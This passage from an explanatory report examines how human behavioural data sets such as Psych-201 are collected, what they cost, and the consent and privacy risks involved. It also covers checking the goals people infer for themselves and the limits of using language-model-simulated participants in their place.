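Anyone combining data from many laboratories must decide what to keep. The makers of Psych-101 transcribed 160 experiments by hand and simplified the instructions where they saw fit. For Psych-201, according to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, researchers answered a public call on social media and submitted their own transcripts, and the organisers reviewed these lightly for obvious formatting and programming faults. Each experiment therefore has its own rules about whom to exclude. People may seem more careful in one task than in another because one laboratory had stricter rules.

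Automation went further in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), which supplied the 210 experiments behind the model Socrates. A language model rewrote every study as a description of the person, what they saw and how they answered. This format suits surveys, but it has no separate place for what the same person did a moment earlier, which may be one reason Socrates did so badly on Psych-101.

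Text also leaves out much of the evidence of how a person decides. *Seamless Interaction* (2025), a large collection of filmed conversations, warns that its automatic transcripts omit hesitations and false starts. In about 98% of sessions, the transcript gives at least one word an implausible duration. Transcripts also don't capture time pressure, which Orr and colleagues stressed in their criticism of Centaur, so a hurried mistake can look like poor reasoning.

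Using the same scoring rule across tasks can hide an assumption about people's goals. If every gambling task counts the option with the higher average payoff as correct, a cautious person who knows exactly what they want gets a low score. Fernandez and colleagues gave their gambling task no accuracy score for this reason. The safest policy is to store the original events (each key press, its time and what was on the screen) and derive transcripts and scores from them, so that others can redo both.

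### What it costs

Short browser tasks are cheap. Participants in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) received $0.80 for six to eight minutes. Those in *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) received a fixed fee of £2.10 for a game that typically took 17 minutes. Rilla and colleagues paid 3,242 people £0.75 each, equivalent to £9 an hour, for a total of about £2,400. At that hourly rate, the 362 hours of Minecraft recordings in BASALT would cost about £3,300, before platform fees and staff.

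Long, skilled demonstrations can be slow and expensive to collect. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, offered up to $1.2 million for text-adventure games annotated with the game master's thoughts. It wanted 100 games of about 300,000 words each, and a writer would probably have needed at least three months to produce one.

Two recent graduates considered that project in 2022, while deciding whether to found an organisation that would collect human data for alignment researchers. They interviewed about 15 researchers. One person at OpenAI estimated that 60% of the work on WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, was data collection. But the graduates concluded that most of the difficulty came from working with people, whoever organised it. Researchers had to see what workers produced, rewrite the instructions and try again, and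 it was hard to hand this over to an outside company. Existing suppliers such as Surge AI were already good, and large laboratories were building their own teams. The graduates found no researcher who was held back enough by data collection to go to great lengths to fix it, so they dropped the idea.

Some of that work has since become easier. In *Closing the Loop*, software turned each experiment into a browser task and put it online. But researchers now have to check that their workers are human, and Zhang and colleagues expect this to make online data more expensive.

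The graduates' interviewees also mostly wanted feedback for particular projects, whereas modelling human error requires data from the same people doing many unrelated tasks. An open call like the one for Psych-201 collects experiments that laboratories have already run for their own purposes, and laboratories rarely share participants. Somebody would have to commission a data set in which the same people do all the tasks, and no single project has much reason to pay for one.

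### Consent and privacy

The checks used to detect machines also record a lot of information about participants. Xu and Malkin logged keystrokes, mouse movements, internet addresses and anything participants copied or pasted. They described the tracking in the consent form and paid everybody, including those they suspected. Even so, a participant who pastes the wrong thing may accidentally reveal a private message.

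People can still be identified from records that have had their names removed. Psych-201 is public and, where available, includes each person's age, gender, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis. With 60 possible ages, two genders and five levels of education, there are 600 combinations, so most people in an experiment with 100 participants could have a combination that nobody else in it shares. A colleague who knew that someone had taken part might then be able to find that person's record and read the rest of it. Publishing ages in ten-year bands would cut the combinations to 60, but it would also blur the age differences that some researchers want to study.

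*MOTOR-Bench* (2026) contains 1,440 short video clips of secondary school pupils doing science experiments in groups. The researchers obtained consent from the pupils, their guardians and the relevant municipal departments, and blurred every face before analysis. Blurring protects the pupils, although a classmate might still recognise someone by their clothes or what they say. Blurring also hides eye movements and facial expressions, which can show whether somebody overlooked an object or chose to ignore it.

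Researchers can ask everyone in a classroom for consent because the list of people is fixed, but recordings made elsewhere may capture people nobody has asked. When demonstrators record themselves cleaning a kitchen, the camera may also catch a visitor, a child or a letter on the table, and a recording of a computer screen may include messages from people who have never heard of the study. The demonstrator cannot consent on behalf of these people. Researchers can let demonstrators review and delete recordings before submitting them, but nobody can recall every copy of a data set once it is public.

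### Checking goals that nobody assigned

When people choose their own goals, researchers have three ways to check what a program has inferred. The example of the smoker who wants to quit shows how each can fail.

One check is to record the same person again. A real goal should appear in more than one session, whereas a momentary impulse should not. But habits and biases are stable too, so a smoker will smoke in both sessions. Researchers also need many participants to judge how stable a measurement is. If scores in two sessions correlate at 0.5 among 30 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73. With 200 people, it runs from 0.39 to 0.60.

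Another way to learn what people want is to ask them. A smoker can say that they want to quit, which no record of their smoking would show. But people may give the answer that sounds best, and some tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. *Disentangling biases in responding from substantive effects in computational psychiatry* (Gillan, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) discusses new evidence that inattention and this habit of agreeing can inflate links between psychiatric symptoms and people's insight into their own performance. Asking "Do you want to quit?" in one session and "Do you want to keep smoking?" in another would reveal the habit, because some people would say yes to both. Participants may also use a chatbot, which can easily write a plausible reason for a choice. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of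 Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though not all of them were using a chatbot.

The remaining option is to show the behaviour to independent judges, who can notice confusion or regret that the person does not mention. However, judges can be confident and still disagree. Ying and colleagues mention a photograph of a dress that people see in different colours, although anyone can measure its true colour. There is no similar way to measure a person's goals. Judges from the same background may also agree because they share a prejudice, such as the belief that nobody could really want to smoke.

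The three checks are most useful together, because they tend to fail for different reasons. If the smoker says in several sessions that they want to quit, throws away their cigarettes and seems to the judges to regret each lapse, it would take several separate coincidences for all three signs to be misleading. When the checks disagree, researchers should record the disagreement in the data set instead of settling it by majority vote.

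### Whether simulated people can fill the gaps

Filling the empty cells of the grid with simulated people avoids the expense of real people and the difficulty of verifying them, and it can expose a faulty method. But a method's success on simulated people shows only that it works when people behave as the simulation assumes. For example, data from a thousand simulated beginners who err according to noisy rationality will support noisy rationality as a theory of beginners, even if real beginners err differently.

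The assumptions are harder to see in simulations by language models. Westwood's program named 95.5% of American state capitals correctly when it played someone with a postgraduate degree, and 30% when it played someone who had not finished high school. No such people took the test, so the figures reflect the model's assumptions about them. A researcher who used these answers to make up for a shortage of less educated participants would add a stereotype to the data.

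*Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* warns that simulated answers can also vary less than real people's, as Ye and colleagues found with the leading assistants. Suppose 70% of real people choose the better of two options that differ in value by 1, but 95% of simulated people do. An observer who learned from the simulation would estimate β at 2.9 instead of 0.85.

Fernandez and colleagues found that the agents in CogArena reproduced 66% of the human preferences and biases that could be tested, such as wanting to save more lives in a moral dilemma. The agents reproduced only 31% of the patterns that good performance requires, such as staying longer at a source of food when the next one is far away. People have written much more about whom to save in a moral dilemma than about how long they stay at a food source. An agent could therefore have learned people's moral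 preferences from text without deciding as people do.

Simulated participants can still save money in the early stages, by revealing confusing questions or faults in the software. They can also help researchers choose which empty cells to fill. To test whether simulated answers can replace real ones, researchers would have to pick some of the empty cells at random, collect real data there and compare the two. The comparison has to include the errors people make and how much people differ from one another, because a simulation can get the average right and still get both of these wrong.
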